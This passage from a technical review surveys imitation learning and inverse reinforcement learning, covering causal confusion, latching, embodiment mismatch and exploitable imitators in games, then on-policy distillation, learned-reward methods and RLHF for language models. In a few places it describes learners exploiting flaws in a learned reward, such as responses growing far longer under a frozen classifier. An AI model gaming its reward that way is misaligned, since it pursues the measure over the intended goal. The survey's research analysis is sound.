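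These results require exactly the right optimal policies or ranking. To test whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. For example, in a one-step choice between A and B, someone who picks A 50.5% of the time seems to prefer A slightly, and someone who picks it 49.5% of the time seems to prefer B slightly. The KL divergence between their policies is only 0.0002, so imitators of the two would behave almost identically. But the inferred rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, and a learner that fully optimised them would always choose A in one case and always B in the other.

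### Assumptions and other evidence

People often agree about each other's aims, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, since they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and propose building a minimal set of them into the learner so that it can infer goals too.

One possible assumption is that people plan sensibly but with limited effort. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a person who searches for a partial plan, acts on it and then replans in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Under this model, a failed attempt can still reveal the goal. T-REX and D-REX also need assumptions to infer a goal from imperfect demonstrations. T-REX assumes that a judge's ranking reflects the goal, and D-REX assumes that adding noise makes behaviour worse.

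Another approach is to collect evidence other than demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers a person who ignores a feature of a task, such as how close a robot's arm comes to a laptop. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so it explains in plain language what it has inferred. The person can then respond with corrective demonstrations.

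Strictly speaking, the argument still applies, because answers and rankings are behaviour too, and Christiano's table would already include what the person says when asked. A learner still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. But that is easier to check than the assumption that they act near-optimally in every state, and it is also weaker, since a person who drives badly can usually still say which of two drives was better.

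### The case for stopping at imitation

A more cautious response is to match the demonstrator's behaviour without inferring the goal. The bound on the return gap does not depend on knowing the reward, so a learner that matches closely does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's real goal, whatever that is. A learner that optimises an inferred reward has no such guarantee when the inference is wrong.

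In the road-and-ditch example, perfect driving would raise the expert's average reward from 0.978 to 0.980. A learner that got the sign of the reward wrong would stay in the ditch and average −1. If those are the only two possibilities, optimising the inferred reward beats copying the expert only if the sign is more than 99.89% likely to be right. For the clumsy driver, who leaves more room for improvement, the threshold is 92%. A reversed sign is an extreme error, but whenever a demonstrator is already close to the maximum reward, a learner can lose much more by inferring the reward wrongly than it can gain by inferring it correctly.

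A learner can be cautious without copying every detail of the demonstrator's behaviour. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward without matching the demonstrator's distribution, if it knows that the true reward belongs to a small class. For instance, when a question has many correct answers, the learner need not reproduce the demonstrator's preferences among them. The paper also stresses that apprenticeship learning methods can separate the demonstrator from the current policy using a reward that isn't the true one, or even one that explains the demonstrations.

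The protection applies only once the learner is close to the demonstrator, and even a learner that closely matches how often the demonstrator does each thing can still cause a rare disaster. Adversarial methods also optimise a learned reward during training, so a learner that stops short of a match may have exploited flaws in that reward, as agents with survival bias do. Copying also preserves the demonstrator's mistakes, which is a poor outcome if the demonstrator is bad at the task. Imitation alone is not enough when a task requires better decisions than any available expert makes, and Christiano expects this to be true of many important uses of AI.

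## What if the imitator sees, knows or can do different things from the demonstrator?

Copying is safe only if the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. The guarantees so far assume that the learner has the same observations and body as the demonstrator, and that nobody else reacts to what the learner does. A robot that learns from people rarely meets all these conditions.

### Braking because the brake light is on

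In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two cars that learn to drive by BC from camera images. One sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

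Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road with probability 0.01 per step and, once there, leaves with probability 0.1 per step. The expert brakes exactly when the pedestrian is in the road, and a light shows whether the car braked on the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" agrees with the expert on 98.2% of recorded steps. But when a car follows this rule, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes.

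De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect by adding the previous action to the learner's input in five standard tasks. With this extra input, the cloned policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but they needed many more demonstrations than without it or failed completely. On the Atari game Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but lowered the score. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A learner that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

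Matching state marginals should fix this, because the mistake changes which states the learner visits. In the pedestrian example, the light is on for 9.1% of the expert's steps and none of the learner's. To match how often the pedestrian and the light occur together, a learner has to brake exactly when the pedestrian is there.

The experimental support is thinner. De Haan and colleagues used five tasks, and matching is known to have worked on only one of them, the one-legged robot Hopper. On that task, the extra input made no significant difference to GAIL, which matches states and actions together, but GAIL needed about 1,500 practice episodes. Their own method, which tries out policies that ignore different inputs and compares their total rewards, needed only tens of episodes. GAIL never rose above chance on the Atari games, and they did not run it on MountainCar.

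*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports the opposite result. Every baseline, including GAIL, failed when given a nuisance input of this kind. The results may disagree because this paper tested zero-shot transfer, in which the policy gets no practice under the test conditions. Practice can reveal that a cue is false only if relying on the cue leads to mistakes during practice.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested a harder case. A simulated ant has to cross a maze without seeing which way its body points. It has a compass, but a hidden wind disturbs the reading. In the recordings, the compass correlates with the expert's turns, so when the wind changes, an ant that relies on the same readings runs into walls. Methods that used every input had success rates near zero. With the compass removed, GAIL reached 85% of the expert's success rate on a medium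 maze but only 13% on a large one, where it seldom got far enough to learn the later turns. Two methods that reuse old experience averaged about 90% across the tasks. Deciding to remove the compass requires enough knowledge of the causes involved.

### Recognising the expert by the furniture

Adversarial methods have a version of this problem that BC lacks, because the discriminator is trained to detect any difference between expert and learner, whether or not it matters to the task.

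In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. A version of GAIL that ends the learner's episodes once they start to look successful scored about 165 out of 200. When they added two irrelevant blocks to the table, its score fell to about 30, while BC's stayed about the same. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise the expert from those positions alone.

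A control experiment confirmed the cause: when the learner's episodes started from the block positions in the demonstrations, the shortcut no longer worked and GAIL did much better. The expert and learner had the same true distribution of block positions, so the failure came from estimating the divergence from a small sample. General-purpose regularisation cannot prevent this, because the discriminator has to detect the red block's position from the image and can detect the other blocks' positions in the same way.

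The proposed remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, when neither expert nor learner has done anything yet. Any difference between the expert's frames and the learner's at this stage must be irrelevant to the task, so training penalises the discriminator for telling them apart. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks, but it also needed random distortions of the images and scored about 10 without them.

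In another test, the expert's gripper had a different colour from the learner's. No amount of data helps, because the learner cannot change its gripper's colour. Every policy has the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert, $\log 2$, and an ideal discriminator gives every policy a reward of zero. TRAIL still learned the task, because the early frames also show the colour, so in effect colour no longer counts towards the match.

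### An expert who knows something the learner does not

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whoever opens a box finds a prize. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because in all its data the choice of box revealed where the prize was.

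The error is to treat its own action as evidence. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The first is right for the expert's actions, and the second for the learner's own, which it chose without knowing $\theta$. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action imposed from outside, which carries no information about what came before it.

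Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to each other arm, by 3. But a learner that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double, and the learner's belief that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%. In one of their sample runs, arm 1 was the best, but the learner pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and was paid five times.

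Engineers had already noticed this habit in driving systems that repeat their last steering or braking command. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call it the latching effect. They varied the expert's error rate $\epsilon$ and the rate $\eta$ at which the feedback is wrong, and ran each learner for 2,000 steps. With some settings, a learner that treated its own pulls as the expert's ended up on the correct arm only one time in five, which is chance, but with slightly different settings it matched the expert.

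A short calculation explains the sharp boundary. Take a learner already convinced of a wrong arm, and ask whether its odds against the true best arm rise or fall on average. They rise, and the learner stays stuck, if

$$\Big(1-\tfrac54\epsilon\Big)\log\frac{4(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon} \;>\; \Big(1-\tfrac34\epsilon\Big)(1-2\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

The left side is the false evidence from the learner's own pulls, and the right side is the real evidence from the feedback. With an expert who errs 40% of the time, the learner escapes latching only if the feedback is wrong on less than about 14% of pulls. With an expert who errs 10% of the time, the limit is about 3%. A better expert makes latching worse because its actions reveal more about the hidden fact.

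### When practice cures latching

More demonstrations don't help. Ortega and colleagues point out that once the learner's action departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. One solution is to have an expert who knows the fact label the learner's own episodes, as in DAgger.

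The other solution is to let the learner interact with the environment while it matches the expert. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner that matches rewards over its own runs, as GAIL does, can earn as much per step as the expert in the long run if three conditions hold. The policy must see the episode's history, and that history must eventually reveal the hidden fact, which is impossible on the slot machines if the feedback is wrong half the time. Early mistakes must also do no lasting damage, since the learner has to guess at first. For a learner trained only on recordings, the equivalent bound adds up the errors from every step, so a bad start can count against the learner forever.

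The experiments did not test GAIL. On the slot machines, both learners were given the exact probabilities and differed only in how they updated their beliefs. The simulated-robot experiments compared BC with DAgger on two robots that had to run at a speed only the expert knew. Adding the last five steps of history to the learner's input lowered BC's score but not DAgger's.

Inferring hidden factors from history is only a partial remedy. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates factors hidden only from the learner from those hidden from the expert too. A learner can infer the first kind from history because the expert responded to them. The second kind only adds misleading correlations, which the paper's method removes using earlier parts of each trajectory.

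### A robot that cannot climb stairs

A learner with a different body may be unable to match the expert even if it knows everything the expert knows. When the dynamics differ, the learner usually can't exactly match the expert's state-action marginal and has to settle for the nearest behaviour it can produce. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) argues that no policy can match the marginal in this case, which is slightly too strong. If the only difference were that every change of state took ten times as long, the same policy would have the same long-run marginal.

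Suppose a person delivers parcels to the first floor in trips of 10 steps: 4 in the lobby, 2 on the stairs and 4 upstairs. A wheeled robot cannot use the stairs. On each trip, it can wait in the lobby for all 10 steps or take a lift, which the person never uses. A fast lift takes 2 steps, so the robot can still spend 4 steps in the lobby and 4 upstairs. A slow lift takes 8, which leaves 1 step in the lobby and 1 upstairs. The table shows how often the robot takes the lift if it matches the person's average state marginal as closely as possible.

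| | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Fast lift | 0% of trips | 77% of trips |
| Slow lift | 0% of trips | 14% of trips |

A robot whose goal was to deliver parcels would take the lift every time. A robot minimising reverse KL never does, since a single step in a place the person never visits makes the divergence infinite, while waiting in the lobby gives a divergence of only 0.92. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite if the robot takes the lift, but it still penalises time spent there, so the slow lift is hardly worth using. Forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never visit the stairs. Unreachable hand-made targets cause the same difficulty, but here the target came from a competent demonstrator.

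One response is to imitate only what the learner can reach. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts imitation to states accessible under all the dynamics involved. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) replaces each demonstrated next state with a nearby one that the learner can reach in one step.

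*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* trains a network to reconstruct the robot's own movements. The worse the network reconstructs a demonstrated movement, the less weight that movement gets. In one test, a point had to reach a goal without breaking a speed limit, and half of the 20 demonstrations exceeded that limit. Ordinary matching of transitions succeeded in 15% of trials, and the weighted version succeeded in 90%. When only two of five demonstrated paths were feasible, the success rates were 50% without weighting and 100% with it.

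Such methods work when some of the demonstrations suit the robot. If the person takes the stairs on every trip, the robot would not learn to take the lift from those trips with the stairs removed.

### Translating between bodies

A more ambitious approach learns which situations for one robot correspond to which for another. In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 400 expert trajectories from one robot arm and needed a policy for a different arm. For the new arm, they had one labelled expert trajectory and a collection of mostly random ones. Their method, AdaptDICE, learns to map the new arm's states and actions to the old arm's so that the old arm's value estimates stay consistent from one step to the next. It then clones the actions in the new arm's data, weighting each by a density ratio estimated partly from the old arm, through the mapping,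 and partly from the new arm's own data. They ran the same test on simulated walking robots with altered bodies.

| Task | Weights from the old body | Weights from the new body | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 4.3 | 11.9 | 38.5 |
| Opening a door | 60.1 | 58.1 | 139.5 |
| Wiping a table | 2.9 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| HalfCheetah | −2.0 | −2.3 | 4,171 |
| Hopper | 2,039 | 2,534 | 2,290 |
| Ant | 1,048 | 3,922 | 3,673 |

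Data from the old body helped on four tasks and slightly hurt on two. Scores varied widely between runs on HalfCheetah (a standard deviation of 2,659) and on wiping a table.

The labelled trajectory matters despite its small size. A rival method that aligns the two bodies without expert data from the new body scored close to zero on block lifting. Chu and colleagues suspect it failed because many alignments fit equally well. For instance, a mirror image preserves every distance, so an arm that reaches left whenever it should reach right can look perfectly aligned.

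### Other agents can exploit an exact copy

Finally, the imitator's surroundings may differ from the expert's. In a game with several players, the other players may change their behaviour once an imitator takes the expert's place.

*Matching Multiple Experts* studies experts who play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. It uses the Nash gap to measure how exploitable the imitators are. This gap is the most any one player could gain by deviating while the others keep their strategies. If the imitators match the state-action marginal exactly and the experts visit every state, the gap is zero. The paper proves that if either condition fails, the gap can grow in proportion to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the worst possible rate.

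Matching states alone fails in a game with two players who share a reward. The experts always choose the same action and earn an average of 2/3 per step. The imitators visit each state as often as the experts do, but they choose different actions and earn −1 per step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap in discounted return is at least 167.

Unvisited states are more troubling, because an imitator can match the expert's marginal perfectly and still behave differently in them. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge every day. The first always crosses first and gets 1 point, while the second waits and gets 0.5. If the second pushed in, the first would hold its ground and both would get nothing, so the second never tries. The recordings therefore don't show how the first driver would respond to a challenge, and an imitator that would back down has exactly the expert's marginal.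 Once the second driver discovers this, it can push in every day and double its score. For a single learner, behaviour in states that neither it nor the expert ever reaches has no effect, but here another player can take the learner to those states on purpose.

Small errors are almost as dangerous as unvisited states. The paper constructs games in which the experts visit every state, but visit one so rarely that a mistake there adds almost nothing to the BC error. That mistake still completely changes another player's best response. There is also no efficient way to compute even the smallest Nash gap that a given matching error allows. The paper proves that this computation is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when the game is fully known.

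If each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the others do, the Nash gap is at most $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $n$ players with a BC error of $\varepsilon$. For two players with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.001, this bound is 40, where the largest possible gap is 200. Low matching error limits how much the imitators lose when everyone keeps to their strategy, but it does not in general limit how much an opponent can gain by deviating.

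### Failures that survive a perfect match

Better matching can help only if the failure increases the divergence. It does for the car that waits for its brake light, and for the learner stuck on the wrong slot machine once the recorded history includes the payouts. Both behave measurably unlike the expert, and a better policy is available. With the memorised blocks, the estimate of the divergence is flawed, which more data or a better discriminator can fix.

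In the examples of the stairs and the gripper's colour, by contrast, no policy brings the divergence to zero. Someone has to decide which departures from the expert are acceptable, and that requires knowing what the task is for.

In the remaining cases the divergence is already zero. These include the imitator at the bridge and any learner that matched the expert through a cue that later changes its meaning, like the ant's compass. The simplest example is the boxes with the prize and the frog. If the recordings show only which box the expert opened, and each box held the prize half the time, a learner that tosses a coin matches the expert exactly but finds the frog on half its attempts. Recording what was in the opened box would reveal the problem, but the learner still could not do better without being told where the prize is.

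## Does the divergence view carry over to language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision problem like the ones in robotics. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule adds that token to the end of the text. The demonstrations are texts written by people or other models.

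### Every piece of text has only one past

A language model can reach a given piece of text only by writing exactly those tokens in that order, whereas a car can reach the same point on a road by many routes. The model's state therefore contains the whole history, so two models with the same state-action marginal produce every complete text with the same probability, even if the original writer's choices depended on something many pages earlier. Matching the states alone works just as well because each state shows which tokens led to it, so text has no equivalent of the two drivers who shared a state marginal but drove differently.

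Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict each token of the demonstrated texts from the tokens before it. This is BC, so by the trajectory identity it minimises the forward KL between distributions over whole texts. For texts of $T$ tokens, that divergence is $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the average KL at the $i$-th token.

In robotics, BC leaves out the state term of the divergence between marginals. In text, the state term is made of the same token losses. A state-action pair at position $t$ is just the first $t$ tokens of a text, so the KL at that position is $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. Averaging over positions gives

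$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \Vert \rho_\pi) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{T-i+1}{T}\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Matching marginals under the forward KL is therefore SFT with more weight on early tokens, because an early mistake changes every later state. For texts of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.01 nats per token, the KL is 10 nats between the distributions over whole texts and about 5 nats between the marginals.

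Wulfmeier and colleagues describe IRL as matching the states the expert visits as well as its actions. For the forward KL, matching states only changes how heavily each token's loss is weighted. If IRL beats SFT on text, the advantage has to come from a different divergence, from regularisation, or from training on text the model generated.

A language model can easily practise on its own writing because it needs no simulator to produce text, but this practice may help less than it does in robotics. A wrong token stays in the text, which makes mistakes hard to recover from. Wulfmeier and colleagues use this to explain why adding the model's own samples to training barely improved its accuracy on school mathematics problems, although it did make the answers more varied. A model can still write "that was wrong" and start again, but finished texts seldom include such corrections for it to learn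 from.

### A teacher that scores the learner's own text

When the demonstrator is another language model, the learner may have access to its probabilities as well as samples of its writing. It can then compute a log density ratio without training a discriminator. On-policy distillation uses this to train a student model on text that the student itself has written. The usual objective is the reverse KL over whole responses, which, as Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, splits exactly into a sum over tokens:

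$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \Vert p_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple implementation. The student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, and each token receives a reward of $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi$. Reinforcement learning then updates the student. The lab names DAgger as an inspiration because in that method, too, an expert evaluates states that the learner has reached by itself.

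The resemblance to DAgger is closer than the formula suggests. The lab uses a discount factor of zero, so each token is penalised only for its own mismatch with the teacher, not for later mismatches it leads to. Suppose the teacher opens half its replies with A and half with B. After A the student can match the teacher perfectly, but after B a divergence of 1 nat remains however long it trains. The full objective would lead the student to open with A 73% of the time, to avoid the replies it can't finish well, whereas a discount factor of zero keeps it at 50%. The lab acknowledges that a positive discount factor is more correct mathematically, but found that it didn't help in practice.

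The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Further training | Average score | Solved at least once in 64 tries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
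| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the computation, although it requires a stronger teacher that has already been trained. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised a model's score on the same competition from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates by extrapolation that SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation.

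The lab also calls this reward "unhackable", because a low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to what the student writes. That is true, but the reward measures only how likely each token is given the text before it. In one of the lab's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The reward penalises the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the wrong final answer, which is entirely predictable by then.

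Distilling from a better teacher can make the student worse. Li and colleagues took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and used its earlier version, from before that training, as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. They then used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to the same level as in the first experiment. The bound from the first section guarantees the teacher's score only if the student gets close to the teacher. This student moved towards the teacher's behaviour, but for a model of its size that meant returning to how it behaved before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's signal becomes less reliable further into a response.

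### Learning a reward from demonstrations

If the learner has only samples of the demonstrator's text, it again needs something like a discriminator. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared SFT with GAIL and with IQLearn, an IRL method that needs no discriminator, on models with up to 3 billion parameters. They had to start GAIL from a model already trained by SFT, and found it very hard to stabilise on one of the two model families.

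Their version of IQLearn adds one term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The network's outputs determine both $\pi$ and the value $v$. The expression in the inner brackets is the reward that would make $\pi$ soft-optimal, so the penalty keeps the implied rewards small. SFT does not constrain $v$, because adding a constant to all the outputs in one state changes $v$ but not the token probabilities.

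The benefit from the penalty presumably comes from how a real network generalises. Each piece of text has only one predecessor, so with one demonstration per prompt, a flexible enough network could choose $v$ to make the penalty vanish without changing its policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues report small gains in accuracy, larger gains in variety, and less overfitting on small datasets.

The learned rewards also partly reflected quality. On a summarisation task, their rank correlation with a standard measure of word overlap was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a reward taken from the SFT model. Their rank correlation with the correctness of mathematics answers was only 0.17. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues, however, that an SFT model can provide a usable reward for each token if one subtracts the log-probabilities of an earlier checkpoint.

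Later work has applied adversarial training to models that reason before they answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward from an expert's written reasoning. The method outperformed SFT in most settings, and using the reward to choose among a model's answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the reference set contain written reasoning. The discriminator is a second language model, the judge, which is given a question and an answer but not the reasoning the learner wrote out. It estimates the probability $D$ that the answer came from the reference set, and the learner's reward is $D$ itself.

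This method matched reinforcement learning with an exact answer check on multiplying four-digit numbers. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, it outperformed reinforcement learning with the exact check on a task of combining given numbers into an expression with a given value, while SFT on the same reference answers reached about 45%. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, since Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the alternatives and reported each method's best score during training. They also tested it on writing abstracts for medical research grants, where no exact check exists. Scientists found the trained model's abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading commercial models.

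Bou and colleagues justify their reward with a result from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which states that maximising $D$ under an optimal discriminator minimises the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, another f-divergence. The average of $D$ has the right value, but the gradient test gives $D^2$ as the correct reward for that divergence. The error is harmless here, unlike in FAIRL, because $D$ rises with the density ratio and is therefore the correct reward for a different f-divergence.

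### Matching eight features instead of the text

A discriminator given the full text can use any difference between demonstrations and the model's responses to tell them apart, as the one that memorised the positions of irrelevant blocks did. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) limits the discriminator's input. Its method, PARED, treats a whole response as a single action and reduces it to eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products estimates the probability $D$ that a response is a demonstration. The response's reward is $\log D$, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

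The classifier has one weight for each of 44 quantities, and these weights show what the reward favours. However, the classifier can detect only differences in the averages of those quantities. A model could match the demonstrations on all 44 averages and still get every fact wrong, as long as the errors didn't affect the helpfulness scores, which a language model assigns.

The main experiments trained small Qwen and Gemma models on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. A further test, for a general audience, used a different set of prompts, UltraFeedback. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, excluding ties. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer each demonstration to a saved response from Qwen, even when the model being trained is Gemma.

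| Training | Qwen | Gemma | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% | – |
| SFT, then maximise helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | 75.9% | – |

PARED improved on SFT in all three cases when it came second. On Gemma, though, simply maximising the two scores worked much better than learning their weights from the demonstrations.

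It is also doubtful that the gains after SFT came from closer imitation. Wiliński and colleagues found that the distance between the features of the model and those of the demonstrations increased during PARED in all three cases. For Qwen it tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while judged quality improved. Part of the change was in length, and they concede that their judge may favour certain styles or longer responses.

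Response length also shows the effect of not updating the reward as the policy changes. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, after SFT, and froze it. The classifier scored longer responses as more like demonstrations, so the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, it ranked a demonstration above the model's response only about 8% of the time. The win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% with regular refitting, which kept the length to about 648 tokens.

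GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, not humans, wrote the demonstrations, despite the paper's title. The results are therefore evidence about imitating stronger models, as judged by a separate model.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, use far richer features, the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model. For each prompt, training reduces the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and the features of the demonstrated continuation. A continuation earns more reward for resembling the demonstration and less for resembling the model's other continuations, which discourages the model from producing nearly the same continuation every time.

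This beat SFT on coding and translation. It even reached a lower prediction loss on unseen text, although SFT trains on prediction loss. A state term adds nothing new to the forward KL here, so the improvement looks like better generalisation from the same demonstrations. After SFT alone, the mismatch in features grew with the length of the continuation. Even a perfect model would show some growth, but Jelassi and colleagues attribute part of it to the same compounding errors that affect BC in robots.

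### What a match with the text leaves out

Jelassi and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for code that passes tests. Its accuracy rose, but its prediction loss and feature mismatch both became worse than before training. The model got better at the task by moving away from the demonstrations, which any learner must do to outperform its demonstrator.

Finished text also omits the work behind it. In the arithmetic task of Bou and colleagues, the reference set contained correct expressions but none of the trial and error needed to find them. SFT had to learn to produce the expression directly, whereas the adversarial learner could work it out first. Writers also know things that their text doesn't mention, so a model that imitates their confident statements may lack the knowledge behind them. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which student models picked up a teacher's style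 and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

Some of what people write is not worth reproducing. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that language models repeat the offensive, biased and dishonest content of their training data. A model that matched this data perfectly would produce such content as often as people do.

Demonstrations contain qualities that a test of correctness misses, such as tone and clarity. *Right in the Right Way* therefore multiplies a discriminator's score by the result of an exact check, so the model receives a reward only for correct answers, and a larger one if they resemble human answers.

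### Preferences define a different target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model $r(x)$ learns to predict those choices, and the language model then maximises the reward minus a penalty for leaving its starting distribution $\pi_0$. Korbak and colleagues show that this too is divergence minimisation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert p^*) + \text{constant}, \qquad p^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

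The model minimises the reverse KL to a target $p^*$, much as in SMM with a designed target. Suppose the starting model gives a helpful reply 30% of the time, an evasive one 60% and a rude one 10%, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the target is 78% helpful, 21% evasive and 0.5% rude. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues cite many experiments in which maximising reward made text repetitive and less fluent.

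Since the target has a formula, other divergences can replace the reverse KL. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested four divergences in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, using models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In general, reverse KL satisfied the preferences best but gave the least varied text, forward KL did the opposite, and Jensen-Shannon fell in between. When the task was to include a particular word, the model trained with forward KL ended up further from the target than the others, even when measured by forward KL, probably because its rewards were so noisy.

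Go and colleagues use the density ratio $u$ as their forward KL reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues had concluded that this reward gives no training signal because its average is always 1. Go and colleagues subtract that 1 as a baseline, and the model still moves towards the target. They calculate the ratio from the formula and estimate only a normalising constant, so an imperfect discriminator cannot explain why the method works.

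The target of RLHF, $p^*$, is the starting model's output distribution reweighted by what raters approve of. It need not match how anyone writes, because people often approve of answers they could not have written. Researchers also choose some targets to correct human text. Go and colleagues, for example, trained a model of biographies towards a distribution in which half the texts contain more female than male pronouns.

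That freedom removes the protection a demonstrator provides. A demonstrated distribution at least reflects what a person did, whereas $p^*$ magnifies every error in the reward model. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds against a correctly rated one by $e^5$, or about 148. The raters' judgements are uncertain too. In two well-known projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.
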